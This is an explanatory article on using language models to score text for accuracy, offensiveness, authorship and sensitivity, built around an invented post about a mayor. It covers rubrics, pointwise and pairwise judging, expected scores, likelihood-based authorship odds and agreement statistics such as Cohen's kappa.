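# Using Language Models to Score Text for Accuracy, Offensiveness and Authorship

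## What does it mean for a language model to score a text?

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and it can also rate text. A user gives it a piece of writing, describes the property they care about in ordinary words, and asks for a number or a label. Technology companies use this method to grade chatbots' answers, online platforms use it to decide which posts to take down, and researchers use it to label documents that they would once have paid people to read. The method is cheap and will return a score for almost any property a person can name, but how much the score means depends a good deal on the property.

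In an invented example, someone posts anonymously on a town's message board: "Mayor Dunn pocketed the flood-relief money. Two million came in and my street still has no drains. Crook." A reader could paste this post into a language model and ask whether it is accurate, then whether it is offensive, who wrote it, and whether it is politically sensitive. The reader would change only a few words of the request each time, keeping the same post and model.

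But the standard for a right answer is different for each question. Whether the post is accurate depends on where the money went, and bank records and invoices could settle that regardless of what the people on the board believe. Whether it is offensive depends on the board. "Crook" might pass without comment in a group about local politics but break the rules of a parish newsletter. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk et al., 2026) makes the general point that the same words have different meanings in different communities. The question of authorship has one right answer, a particular person, even if nobody else knows who it is. Political sensitivity has no right answer until someone specifies who might find the post sensitive. The mayor's press office and a national censor would want different posts flagged, and the model is right when it flags what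 the person asking wants flagged.

### The parts of a scoring task

A *scorer* is a language model instructed to give a text a score or label on a stated criterion. Researchers also call it a "judge", "grader" or "autorater". The *criterion* is the property to be scored, as worded by whoever runs the scorer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents scoring as a function, J(x, c) = y, where x is the text, c is the criterion and y is a verdict from a fixed, ordered set such as the whole numbers from 1 to 10. In the flood-money example, x stays the same and c takes four values.

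A *rubric* is a set of written instructions that say what each score on the criterion means. Without one, the model has to rely on a definition from its training, and two people using the same word may end up measuring different things. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, found that several research teams had measured "fluency" differently when using scorers to rate summaries from one shared collection, SummEval. One team used a three-point scale and defined fluency by grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure. Another used one to five stars, with "disfluency", a term for a disorder of speech, at the bottom. A third gave no definition and asked for the more fluent of two summaries, or for a number from 1 to 10. The human raters whose judgements all these teams wanted to match had followed a different procedure, looking at five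 summaries side by side.

That example contains the two main formats. In *pointwise scoring*, the scorer gives a single text its own score. In *pairwise comparison*, it gets two texts and picks the one that does better on the criterion, usually with the option of a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Pointwise scores can miss small differences between texts, and they may shift if the scoring model changes. Comparisons are steadier, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so a hundred posts make 4,950 pairs. A moderator with a single post about a mayor will want a pointwise score.

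A *reference label* is the answer that someone checks a score against, usually a human rating or a known fact. For the flood post, the label might be an auditor's finding for accuracy, a vote among the board's moderators for offensiveness, or a login record for authorship. For political sensitivity, it would be the past decisions of whoever wants the posts flagged.

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "the river burst its", the token "banks" gets a high probability and "sonnet" a tiny one. The model learns these probabilities in training, by predicting the next token over an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web. To write, it selects a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. Scoring uses the same process, with no separate mechanism for accuracy or offensiveness.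 If the text so far consists of the post, the criterion and a request for a number from 1 to 10, the most likely next tokens are digits, and there are several ways to turn their probabilities into a score.

### From word lists to instructions

Automatic scoring of text is much older than language models of this kind. The first moderation tools used lists of forbidden words, which Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, compare to a digital "find and replace". People evaded them by changing a letter or two. Even when nobody had disguised the text, word lists could flag harmless posts and miss harmful ones, as Schmidt and Wiegand (2017) show in *A Survey on Hate Speech Detection using Natural Language Processing*. In one collection of social media threads that reportedly contained a lot of profanity, most annotators saw no hate speech in 48% of the threads. Conversely,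 a remark telling someone to put on a wig and lipstick contains no bad words, but it can still be bullying when the target is a boy on a site for teenagers. Some early systems used hand-written rules to improve on word lists. Spertus's Smokey, from 1997, looked for patterns such as "you" followed by a noun, as in "you bozos", and had politeness rules to reduce false alarms. In the flood post, a word list could have caught "crook" but could not have helped determine whether the mayor took the money.

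The next approach was to have a program learn the pattern from examples. People label a large number of texts as having or lacking some property, and a *classifier* adjusts its internal settings until its output matches their labels. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon's *Ex Machina* (2016) did this for personal attacks on Wikipedia, using more than 100,000 human-labelled comments. The classifier did as well as the pooled judgement of three crowd workers, and was then used to label 63 million further comments. But it was of no direct use for finding anything else, such as threats or spam, which required new labels and a new round of training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out another limitation, which is that a classifier of this kind is never given the rule it is supposed to apply and has to infer it from what the examples have in common.

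An instructed model is given the rule itself. In an early example, *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) tested whether language models could recognise toxic text written by a model. They put a sentence in quotation marks, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. To test for profanity instead of threats, they changed only the description in the question, not the model. They tested six such properties, with 20,000 sentences for each. The smallest model did no better than chance on any of them. The largest version of GPT-2 averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the largest model in the study, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), averaged 87.3%.

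The 87.3% figure measures agreement with Perspective API, the automated comment-rating service that supplied the reference labels. Schick and colleagues also took their descriptions of the properties almost word for word from that service, and they drew the test sentences from the two ends of its scale, which leaves out the doubtful cases in the middle. These limitations don't undermine the main finding that a plain description could partly replace a training set, and did so more fully in larger models.

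Two years later Zheng and colleagues made the practice common in AI evaluation. Chatbots had become good at open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post, for which no answer key exists, and Zheng and colleagues found human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, collected answers from several chatbots, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in pairs. GPT-4's choices matched those of human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts matched each other. They kept the criterion loose, telling GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail together, but not how to weigh them. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) describe the practice, which they trace back to Zheng and colleagues' paper, as the dominant way of evaluating language models.

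The change made it much cheaper to add a new criterion, which used to take thousands of labels and a training run and now takes a sentence. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) reported that the time needed to revise a moderation policy had fallen from months to hours. By 2025 the company was offering a model that takes any written policy along with the text to be checked. Its suggested uses included finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and fake reviews on a review site. Few people would have paid for a labelled dataset on either. Running a scorer is also cheap. The 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested cost between $0.15 and $5 per million tokens of input in April 2026. If a post and its instructions come to 500 tokens, scoring a million posts costs between $75 and $2,500, plus a little for the output, whether the criterion is fake reviews or criticism of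 the mayor.

A sentence does not fully replace labelled data. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model working from the written policy. Palla and colleagues add that a few bad labels matter little in a large dataset, whereas a prompt's wording has to convey the whole meaning of the policy. Someone also still needs reference labels to check whether the scores are any good. In OpenAI's 2023 procedure, policy experts label a small "golden set" of examples, the model labels the same examples without access to their answers, and the experts study the disagreements and rewrite the policy. People now do less labelling, and much of what remains is for checking the scorer rather than training it.

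### Reliability and validity

Checking a scorer means testing both its *reliability*, whether it gives the same answer again when nothing relevant has changed, and its *validity*, whether it measures what you meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these terms from the social sciences into the study of computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness*, where they borrow the short definitions "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" Their simplest example is height. Each measurement equals the person's true height plus some error, and if the errors are random, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But suppose the first two centimetres of the ruler have broken off. Every reading is now two centimetres too high, and averaging a thousand of them makes the result look more certain without correcting it. Repeating a measurement helps with random error, which is a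 problem of reliability, but not with systematic error, which is a problem of validity.

A scorer that rates the flood post "inaccurate" a hundred times out of a hundred is perfectly reliable. But it may be responding to the angry tone and the missing source, in which case it would have given the same rating even if the mayor had been convicted the week before.

Chen and colleagues turn this worry into a test. For each criterion, they sort edits to a text into those that should change the verdict and those that shouldn't. Deleting "Crook" from the flood post makes no difference to whether the money went missing, but it may well change whether the post is offensive. A valid scorer should give the same verdict after the harmless edits and a different one after the others. They note that a scorer can easily be steady for the wrong reasons, like a thermometer welded to one reading. They then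 tested seven scorers on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, using edits such as changing a claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin" to a claim that it does so in all basins. Human annotators decided which edits mattered. With the scorers set to be comparably steady, the verdict stayed the same under about 94% of the harmless edits, but it changed under only 32% of the edits that should have changed it.

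Norman and colleagues found that two widely used models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs yet favoured a text because of its position in the pair. Every pair was shown in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but for Qwen the split was about 69 to 31. Agreement among several scorers does not guarantee sound verdicts either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three models rated legal reasoning. They agreed with one another far more than the three human annotators did, but their ratings followed a different pattern from the humans'.

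Validity is harder to establish than reliability because someone must first decide what the criterion means. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to using models as scorers, adopts a definition from political science, under which a measurement is valid when its scores can be meaningfully interpreted in relation to a concept that has already been defined. People use "offensive" to mean many things. A platform might narrow it to "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", close to Perspective API's definition of toxicity, then write a prompt around that phrase and collect scores. At each step, the result can drift from the intended meaning. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that this also happens within the scorer, since models often score by a different interpretation of a criterion from the one in the instructions, and conflate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Changing one word in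 the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the scorer will measure something different.

Disagreements about validity can come from different values. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this is often the case when people seem to be disputing a formula for a contested concept, which in their paper is fairness. Two moderators who disagree over "crook" may both understand the scorer but want different kinds of message board. The role of values is even clearer with political sensitivity, where the only standard is the wishes of whoever asks for the score. A scorer that flags exactly the posts a censor wants to see is valid by that standard, and the flood post could get the highest score even if every detail in it were true.

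## How does the model arrive at a score?

### Writing a number

The simplest method is to let the model write the score. The prompt contains the flood post, the criterion and a scale, such as offensiveness from 1 to 5. The software running the model then takes the most probable digit, or draws one at random in proportion to the model's probabilities.

The scores that models write out tend to bunch around a few values. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), Licht, Sarkar and colleagues had several models rate political texts from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign adverts either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. The distribution of scores differed from model to model, and none matched that of the human ratings. Scores may bunch partly because some numbers are much more common than others in the training text. In one large collection of text, "25 percent" appears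 about five million times and "24 percent" about one million.

Bunching leads to ties, and a finer scale doesn't necessarily break them. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer was known to be better. It wrote the same number for both answers in 17% of pairs on a 9-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale.

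### Averaging over the possible answers

A written digit discards the probabilities of all the other digits. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed keeping them by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the probabilities of the scores 1 to 5 for the flood post are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. The likeliest answer is 4, so a model that has to write one number will usually write 4. The *expected score* is

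(1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.20) + (4 × 0.40) + (5 × 0.25) = 3.70.

This is the average you would get by drawing an answer from the model many times. It is below 4 because more of the remaining probability lies below 4 than above it. Suppose a second post has probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.07, 0.50 and 0.40. The model would write 4 again, but the expected score is 4.26, so a moderator could tell which post to look at first. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the loss of this information as a main reason a scorer's ratings of two texts can contradict its direct comparison of them.

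In most tests, the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, has worked better than the most likely score. Wang and colleagues found that the average identified the better chatbot answer more often in 92 of 120 comparisons across four models. When GPT-4o wrote the same score for two answers on the 9-point scale, the average was still higher for the better answer 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

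The average is hard to compute for many commercial models, which reveal only a few of their token probabilities, or none. For GPT-4, Liu and colleagues had to draw 20 answers per text and count how often each score appeared. With the probabilities in the flood example, an average of 20 draws would typically differ from 3.70 by about a quarter of a point. A model can also put nearly all its probability on one digit, which leaves the average almost equal to the written score. Licht and colleagues saw this with Llama 3.3 70B, whose scores stayed bunched after averaging.

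The average also hides how spread out the probabilities were. A scorer that put 0.325 on a score of 1 and 0.675 on a score of 5 would also have an expected score of 3.70, even though its probability would be split between "harmless" and "extremely offensive". In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) ran six small models on each text, used another small network to set each model's weight for that text, and merged the six distributions before taking the average. Across ten test conditions, rank correlation with human ratings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.079 higher than when all six models had equal weight. The gain over the best single model in each condition was about 0.04, which is modest for running six models instead of one, and it was statistically clear only after they added six more conditions. The same experiments also compared five scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100.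 Each scale came out best for some combination of model and dataset, so no single scale is a safe recommendation for everything.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A prompt can ask the model to list relevant features of the text, or to reason to a conclusion, before it gives the score. Each token depends on all the text before it, so these notes change the probabilities of the score's digits. An explanation written after the score cannot affect it. A model that has just written "calls the mayor a crook, accuses him of theft, no slurs or threats" may give the flood post a different score from one that answers immediately.

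In G-Eval, the model writes a list of evaluation steps from the criterion once, and the same list then goes into the prompt for every text. When GPT-4 rated summaries, adding the steps raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.500 to 0.514.

Wang and colleagues found that reasoning often made scores worse. Once a model has argued for a high score, it puts most of the probability on that score, so averaging over the possible scores adds little. In one test, asking GPT-4o to reason first cut the standard deviation of its scores from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. With expected scores, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. But smaller models needed reasoning when they had to name the better of two texts. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for scoring, fell from 75% to 33% on one benchmark.

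The models in that study gave brief explanations because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, with more favourable results, at least on some subjects. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning clearly helped them choose between answers to maths and coding problems, where a scorer has to check intermediate steps. On questions of safety and general knowledge it helped little and sometimes did harm, in some cases because it brought in irrelevant considerations. It always used more tokens. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports more positive results. On a multilingual test, the version with reasoning scored 84.5 and the version without it scored 75.6. Giving the version without reasoning examples or a rubric did not close the gap in the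 paper's main experiments. Model size may explain some of the disagreement. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested models that judge responses involving images, small models gained more from reasoning than large ones.

This suggests that if the scorer had the town's invoices, reasoning would help it more in scoring the flood post for accuracy than for offensiveness, where there is much less to check step by step.

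### Adding up yes-or-no answers

A rubric can also split the criterion into yes-or-no questions, so that the score becomes a count. For offensiveness, a board might ask whether a post insults a named person, accuses someone of a crime, uses a slur, makes a threat or contains obscenities. The flood post gets two yeses out of five, or 40 out of 100. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, works this way. The scorer receives the conversation, the chatbot's answer and the whole list of questions, and returns a yes or no to each. A chatbot's score is

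100 × (number of yeses) ÷ (number of questions).

A user who objects to the 40 can see which two answers produced it and dispute them one at a time, which is harder with a bare "4 out of 5". But addition gives every question the same weight, so a post with a slur and a threat would also get 40, and few moderators would consider it equal to the flood post. The board would have to weight the questions, and choosing the weights is again a matter of values.

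Writing good questions takes a lot of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, gives the example of HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations. To save effort, many teams now have a language model write the questions, but these can be much worse than handwritten ones. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared six handwritten checks with a model-generated set on reports known to be correct or flawed. Depending on the scoring model, between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports passed the handwritten checks, but only between 0% and 4.2% passed the generated ones.

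In that study, the six handwritten checks gave nearly the same results whether they were written as a checklist, a paragraph or a series of ratings from 1 to 5, and they caught every flaw in all three formats. When the scorers were asked only for a verdict, with no checks, they passed every correct report but also at least 75% of the reports that omitted a finding, since the prompt had no instruction to look for omissions. So the benefit people credit to checklists may come mostly from having to write down what they want.

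Long lists can also reject many good texts if a text has to pass every item. If each of twelve checks wrongly fails 5% of good texts, and these mistakes are independent, only 54% of good texts (0.95¹²) will pass all twelve.

A scorer can also split up the text instead of the criterion, listing each claim and checking it against a reference. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether this beats a single overall judgement. It was slightly better at catching common misconceptions but worse at judging incomplete answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points on one dataset. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, and a list of its claims won't include the missing ones. Listing the claims in the *reference* and looking for each of them in the answer fixed this, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from 72% with the overall judgement to 93%. Zhang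 had made the incomplete answers by cutting reference answers in half, which is almost exactly the fault this method looks for, so its accuracy would probably be lower on other kinds of omission. Still, checking the flood post's claims one by one could confirm that two million came in and that the street has no drains, without revealing that the post left out a contract to dig them in the spring.

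More elaborate scoring is not necessarily better. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which a simple scorer with a rubric did as well as or better than more complex methods.

### From comparisons to a scale

Pairwise comparison produces a pile of verdicts such as "post A is more offensive than post B". Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual method for turning these into scores in 1952. It gives each text a number, written here as a for post A and b for post B, and assumes that

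P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If A and B have equal numbers, the probability that the scorer picks A is 0.5. If A is ahead by 1, it is 0.73, and if A is ahead by 2, it is 0.88. Software then searches for the numbers that make the recorded verdicts most probable. If the scorer picks A over B in three comparisons out of four, the best-fitting gap between them is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If B beats C equally often, A is 2.2 ahead of C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten, even if the scorer has never compared the two.

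It isn't necessary to compare every pair of texts. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) ranked 1,271 arguments using 13,952 comparisons, about eleven per argument, and counted a tie as one win for each side. *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses the scorer's probabilities instead of its verdicts. Since models often favour a text because of its position, it first averages the probabilities over both orders. If A's chance of winning is 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, 0.7 goes into the formula.

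The resulting scale has no fixed zero, so adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A moderator could learn that the flood post is the twelfth most offensive of a hundred, but not whether any of the hundred breaks the rules, unless someone includes a post that the board has already ruled borderline. The formula also assumes that the texts have a single order. If a scorer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences.

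Comparison is good at separating texts that are similar in quality. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five models judged 403 pairs of chatbot responses. Only one response in each pair made appropriate use of what the chatbot knew about the user. When the models compared the two responses directly, they picked the right one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 5, they put the right one ahead in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and put the wrong one ahead in about 1%. Breaking the ties at random would have raised the accuracy of separate scoring to about 81%, reducing the advantage of comparison from 26 percentage points to about 8.

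The same sensitivity can be a weakness. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the losing answer from a pair and rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, without improving its content. This reversed about 35% of the direct comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. When two answers were designed to be equally good, their separate scores tied at least 84% of the time, but the models declared a tie in at most 7% of direct comparisons, even though the prompt allowed ties. A model that has to choose between two equally good texts will choose on some other basis, and tone is often the most obvious difference between them. A model might therefore judge a forceful anonymous post more offensive when comparing it with another post than when rating it separately.

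### Measuring how probable the text is

*Likelihood scoring* produces a score without asking the model a question. Someone gives the model a description and measures how probable the text is as a continuation. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) introduced this in *GPTScore* as a way to score text on any criterion. To rate the fluency of a summary, they gave the model an instruction to "generate a fluent and grammatical summary" of an article. Instead of having the model write a summary, they fed in the existing one and recorded the probability of each of its tokens, given the instruction, the article and the tokens before it. The score is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, which is easier to work with than a product of hundreds of small numbers.

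For general criteria, evaluators now mostly ask the model for a score instead of calculating one from the probability it assigns to the text. On one set of summaries, Liu and colleagues reported a correlation with human ratings of 0.417 for GPTScore, which uses probabilities, and 0.514 for G-Eval, which asks for a score, using GPT-4. But G-Eval's correlation was only 0.401 with the weaker GPT-3.5, so the difference may be due more to the model than to the method.

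A larger problem is that a text can be improbable for reasons unrelated to the criterion. Every extra token lowers the total, so long texts score worse than short ones. A rare surname such as "Dunn" lowers the flood post's total whether or not the post is offensive. One solution is to score the same text under two descriptions and use only the difference, since the length and the surname affect both scores about equally. This approach suits authorship well because the two descriptions can be two people's writing.

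In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model on the books of each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. They then measured how well each model predicted a book it hadn't been trained on. The model trained on the same author's other books predicted it best every time. They also tested the fifteenth *Oz* book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name but which scholars now credit to Ruth Plumly Thompson. The model trained on Thompson's books predicted it better than the model trained on Baum's.

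*Bayes' rule* turns such a difference into odds. For two candidate authors, A and B,

P(A | text) / P(B | text) = [P(text | A) / P(text | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)],

where the upright bar means "given". The last fraction is the odds before anyone looked at the style, based on things like who had a motive or who was in town. The fraction before it, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the text is under A's model than under B's.

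Suppose the town also receives an anonymous letter of 500 tokens, and A's model predicts it better than B's by 0.02 nats per token. A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so the average token is about 2% more probable under A's model. Over 500 tokens, the difference adds up to 10 nats, which makes the whole letter e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable under A's model. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, the odds are now about 22,000 to 1 that A wrote the letter. With the same advantage per token, the flood post, at roughly 25 tokens, would give odds of only 1.6 to 1.

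The odds of 22,000 to 1 are not credible, because the calculation assumes that the two models are perfect copies of how A and B write. They are rough approximations, and their errors at neighbouring tokens tend to go in the same direction. If the samples of A's writing happened to be about drainage and those of B's about schools, A's model will gain a little at "drains", "sewer" and "culvert". The calculation counts these as three pieces of evidence, but they all reflect the subject of the letter, which is weak evidence of who wrote it. If the 500 tokens contain only as much independent evidence as 50 would, the advantage shrinks to 1 nat and the odds to 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance that A wrote the letter. To find out how reliable an advantage of 0.02 is, one would have to test the models on other letters by A and B and count how often it pointed to the right person. Even then, the rule divides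 all the probability between A and B, although someone else may have written the letter.

Subject matter influences these models. When Stropkay and colleagues removed the function words, such as "the" and "of", and kept only the words that carry content, the models could still reliably recognise six of the eight authors. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to remove this influence. A language model first rewrites the disputed text in a neutral style. The method then measures how probable the original wording is, given the neutral version and one example of the candidate's writing paired with its own neutral version. The neutral version already contains the content, so what remains to predict is mostly style. The method needs no separate model for each author,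 and it outperformed asking similar-sized models whether two texts had the same author. When picking from a list of candidates, it was right 89% of the time on one collection of fan fiction but only 21% on a messy collection of company emails.

Scoring a text by its likelihood and asking the model about it can give quite different answers, even with the same model. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that the model assigned much higher probability to its own writing than to human writing, as one would expect. But these probabilities had little to do with the model's answers when it was asked which text it had written.

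### Models trained to score

All these methods work with a general model that follows instructions. The alternative is to *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on examples of the scores people want. Some fine-tuned models, like Prometheus 2, still accept any criterion described in words, and some apply whatever content policy the user supplies. Others learn a single criterion and output a number for each text. A common way to train these single-criterion models uses the Bradley-Terry formula again. People compare pairs of texts, and training adjusts the model until the gaps between its scores predict their choices. The trained model then scores texts one at a time.

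Licht and colleagues test the main options most directly, using three sets of American political texts. The figures below are rank correlations with scores derived from human comparisons. Both prompted methods used Qwen 2.5 72B with five examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned model, DeBERTa, is around a hundred times smaller.

| Method | Fear of immigration | Negativity of adverts | Grandstanding in Congress |
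|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison with Bradley-Terry | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Expected score on a 1–9 scale | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DeBERTa fine-tuned on 2,000 labelled pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The expected score ranked texts better than pairwise comparison on all three sets and needed far fewer calls to the model. This is surprising because people usually judge more reliably when they compare. Pairwise comparison measured the distances between texts better on two of the three sets, so the choice of method depends partly on whether someone needs a ranking or a measurement. The fine-tuned model had its clearest lead on grandstanding, a concept that needed careful definition, and 500 labelled pairs were enough to match the best prompted model's ranking.

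Fine-tuned scorers do less well outside the task they were trained for. In Wang and colleagues' tests on chatbot answers, the fine-tuned Prometheus 2 reached 75% accuracy using expected scores without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of about the same size, reached 79%, and GPT-4o reached 88%. Zhang cites work showing that the strongest general models handle unfamiliar material better than fine-tuned substitutes do. A town board that plans to use one definition of "offensive" for years could reasonably pay for 2,000 labelled pairs and run its own small fine-tuned model. If it expects to change the definition often, a general model with a good rubric and an expected score is the better choice.

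## How consistent are the scores, and how well do they match human judgement?

The usual way to check scores from any method is to measure the percentage that match human ratings. This percentage is hard to interpret because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. If the town board's moderators call half of a batch of posts offensive, a scorer that decides by tossing a coin will still agree with them on about half of the posts.

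*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If p_o is the share of texts on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which luck alone would make them agree, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. With two equally common labels, p_e is 0.5, so 85% agreement gives

κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

The same 85% agreement means much less when one label is rare. If the moderators and the scorer each call 10% of posts offensive, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa falls to 0.17. A scorer that called every post harmless would agree with the moderators 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

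### Agreement with people, and between people

In the largest test of this kind, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models in March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with reference labels). Each item is a pair of chatbot answers, and the model has to pick the better one.

| Benchmark | Reference label | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
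| MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons) | The answer an expert preferred | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench (350 pairs) | The answer that is objectively correct | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench (2,981 pairs) | The answer marked as the better one in the dataset | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

Chance agreement can't explain all of the large drop from agreement to kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to it. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts 84.8% of the time and had a kappa of 0.49. With two equally common labels, that much agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and with three (first answer, second answer, tie) it would give 0.77. For kappa to be 0.49, chance agreement would have to be about 70%, which would require one label to be far more common than the others, but Norman and colleagues describe the labels as balanced.

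Most of the remaining gap seems to come from ties. The agreement percentage leaves out every pair that the human rater called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, and models seldom declare ties. In the original MT-Bench results, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. If the labels are equally common, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.70 and 0.49. Chance correction therefore accounts for about 15 points of the 36-point drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.49, and ties account for about 21. RewardBench's results fit this explanation. Its labels include no ties, and the formula turns Claude Opus 4.6's 94.3% agreement into a kappa of 0.89, close to the reported 0.88.

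A kappa of 0.5 is also better than it looks, because people don't agree with one another much more than that. Zheng and colleagues' experts agreed with each other 81–82% of the time when ties were excluded and 63–67% when they were included, or kappas of roughly 0.63 and 0.45–0.51. The best models therefore match an expert about as well as another expert would. When Zheng and colleagues showed the experts a GPT-4 judgement that contradicted their own, the experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

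On other material, people agree with each other more, and the models fall further short of human agreement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared scorers with human raters on two datasets. On PandaLM, a broad set of paired answers, the best scorer had a kappa of 0.75, against 0.92 for the human raters. On a set of answers to technical questions, the best scorer reached 0.62, slightly above the human raters' 0.56. A kappa of 0.6 could therefore be poor or about as good as anyone can expect, and it is hard to tell which unless at least two people label the same texts.

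JudgeBench is a harder test because its labels don't depend on taste. Mixtral 8x22B had a kappa of 0.27 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.88. They differed partly because weaker models often fail to notice wrong answers. Model rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on every benchmark. Some of these changes mean little, since models with adjacent ranks on MT-Bench differed by less than 0.01 on average. But Llama's kappa of 0.28 on JudgeBench shows a real weakness that was not apparent from its MT-Bench rank.

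Larger models aren't reliably more accurate. In Yang and colleagues' tests, moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 32-billion version raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one benchmark but left it at about 77–78% on another, PandaLM. A town board would learn more from testing two or three models on a few hundred of its own posts than from a published ranking.

### Asking again about the same text

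*Test-retest reliability* is how often a scorer gives the same verdict when asked again about the same text. Norman and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two runs. They set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to zero. On MT-Bench, alpha ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the 17 models they tested this way.

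In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for that pair. The rate averaged 23.6% in about half of the pairs and 2.9% in the rest. The test was severe because both answers in a typical pair scored above 9 out of 10, the temperature was 1, and the order of the answers was random on each run, so the 13.6% includes any effect of order. At temperature zero, the rate fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

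A model can give different verdicts on the same input, even at temperature zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four commercial models ten times on identical inputs. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts differed from one run to the next, depending on the model and benchmark. The likely cause is that cloud servers process many users' requests together, which slightly changes the rounding in the calculations, though Ayyagari did not test this. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, found a result consistent with this explanation. They ran four small models on their own hardware, and repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts.

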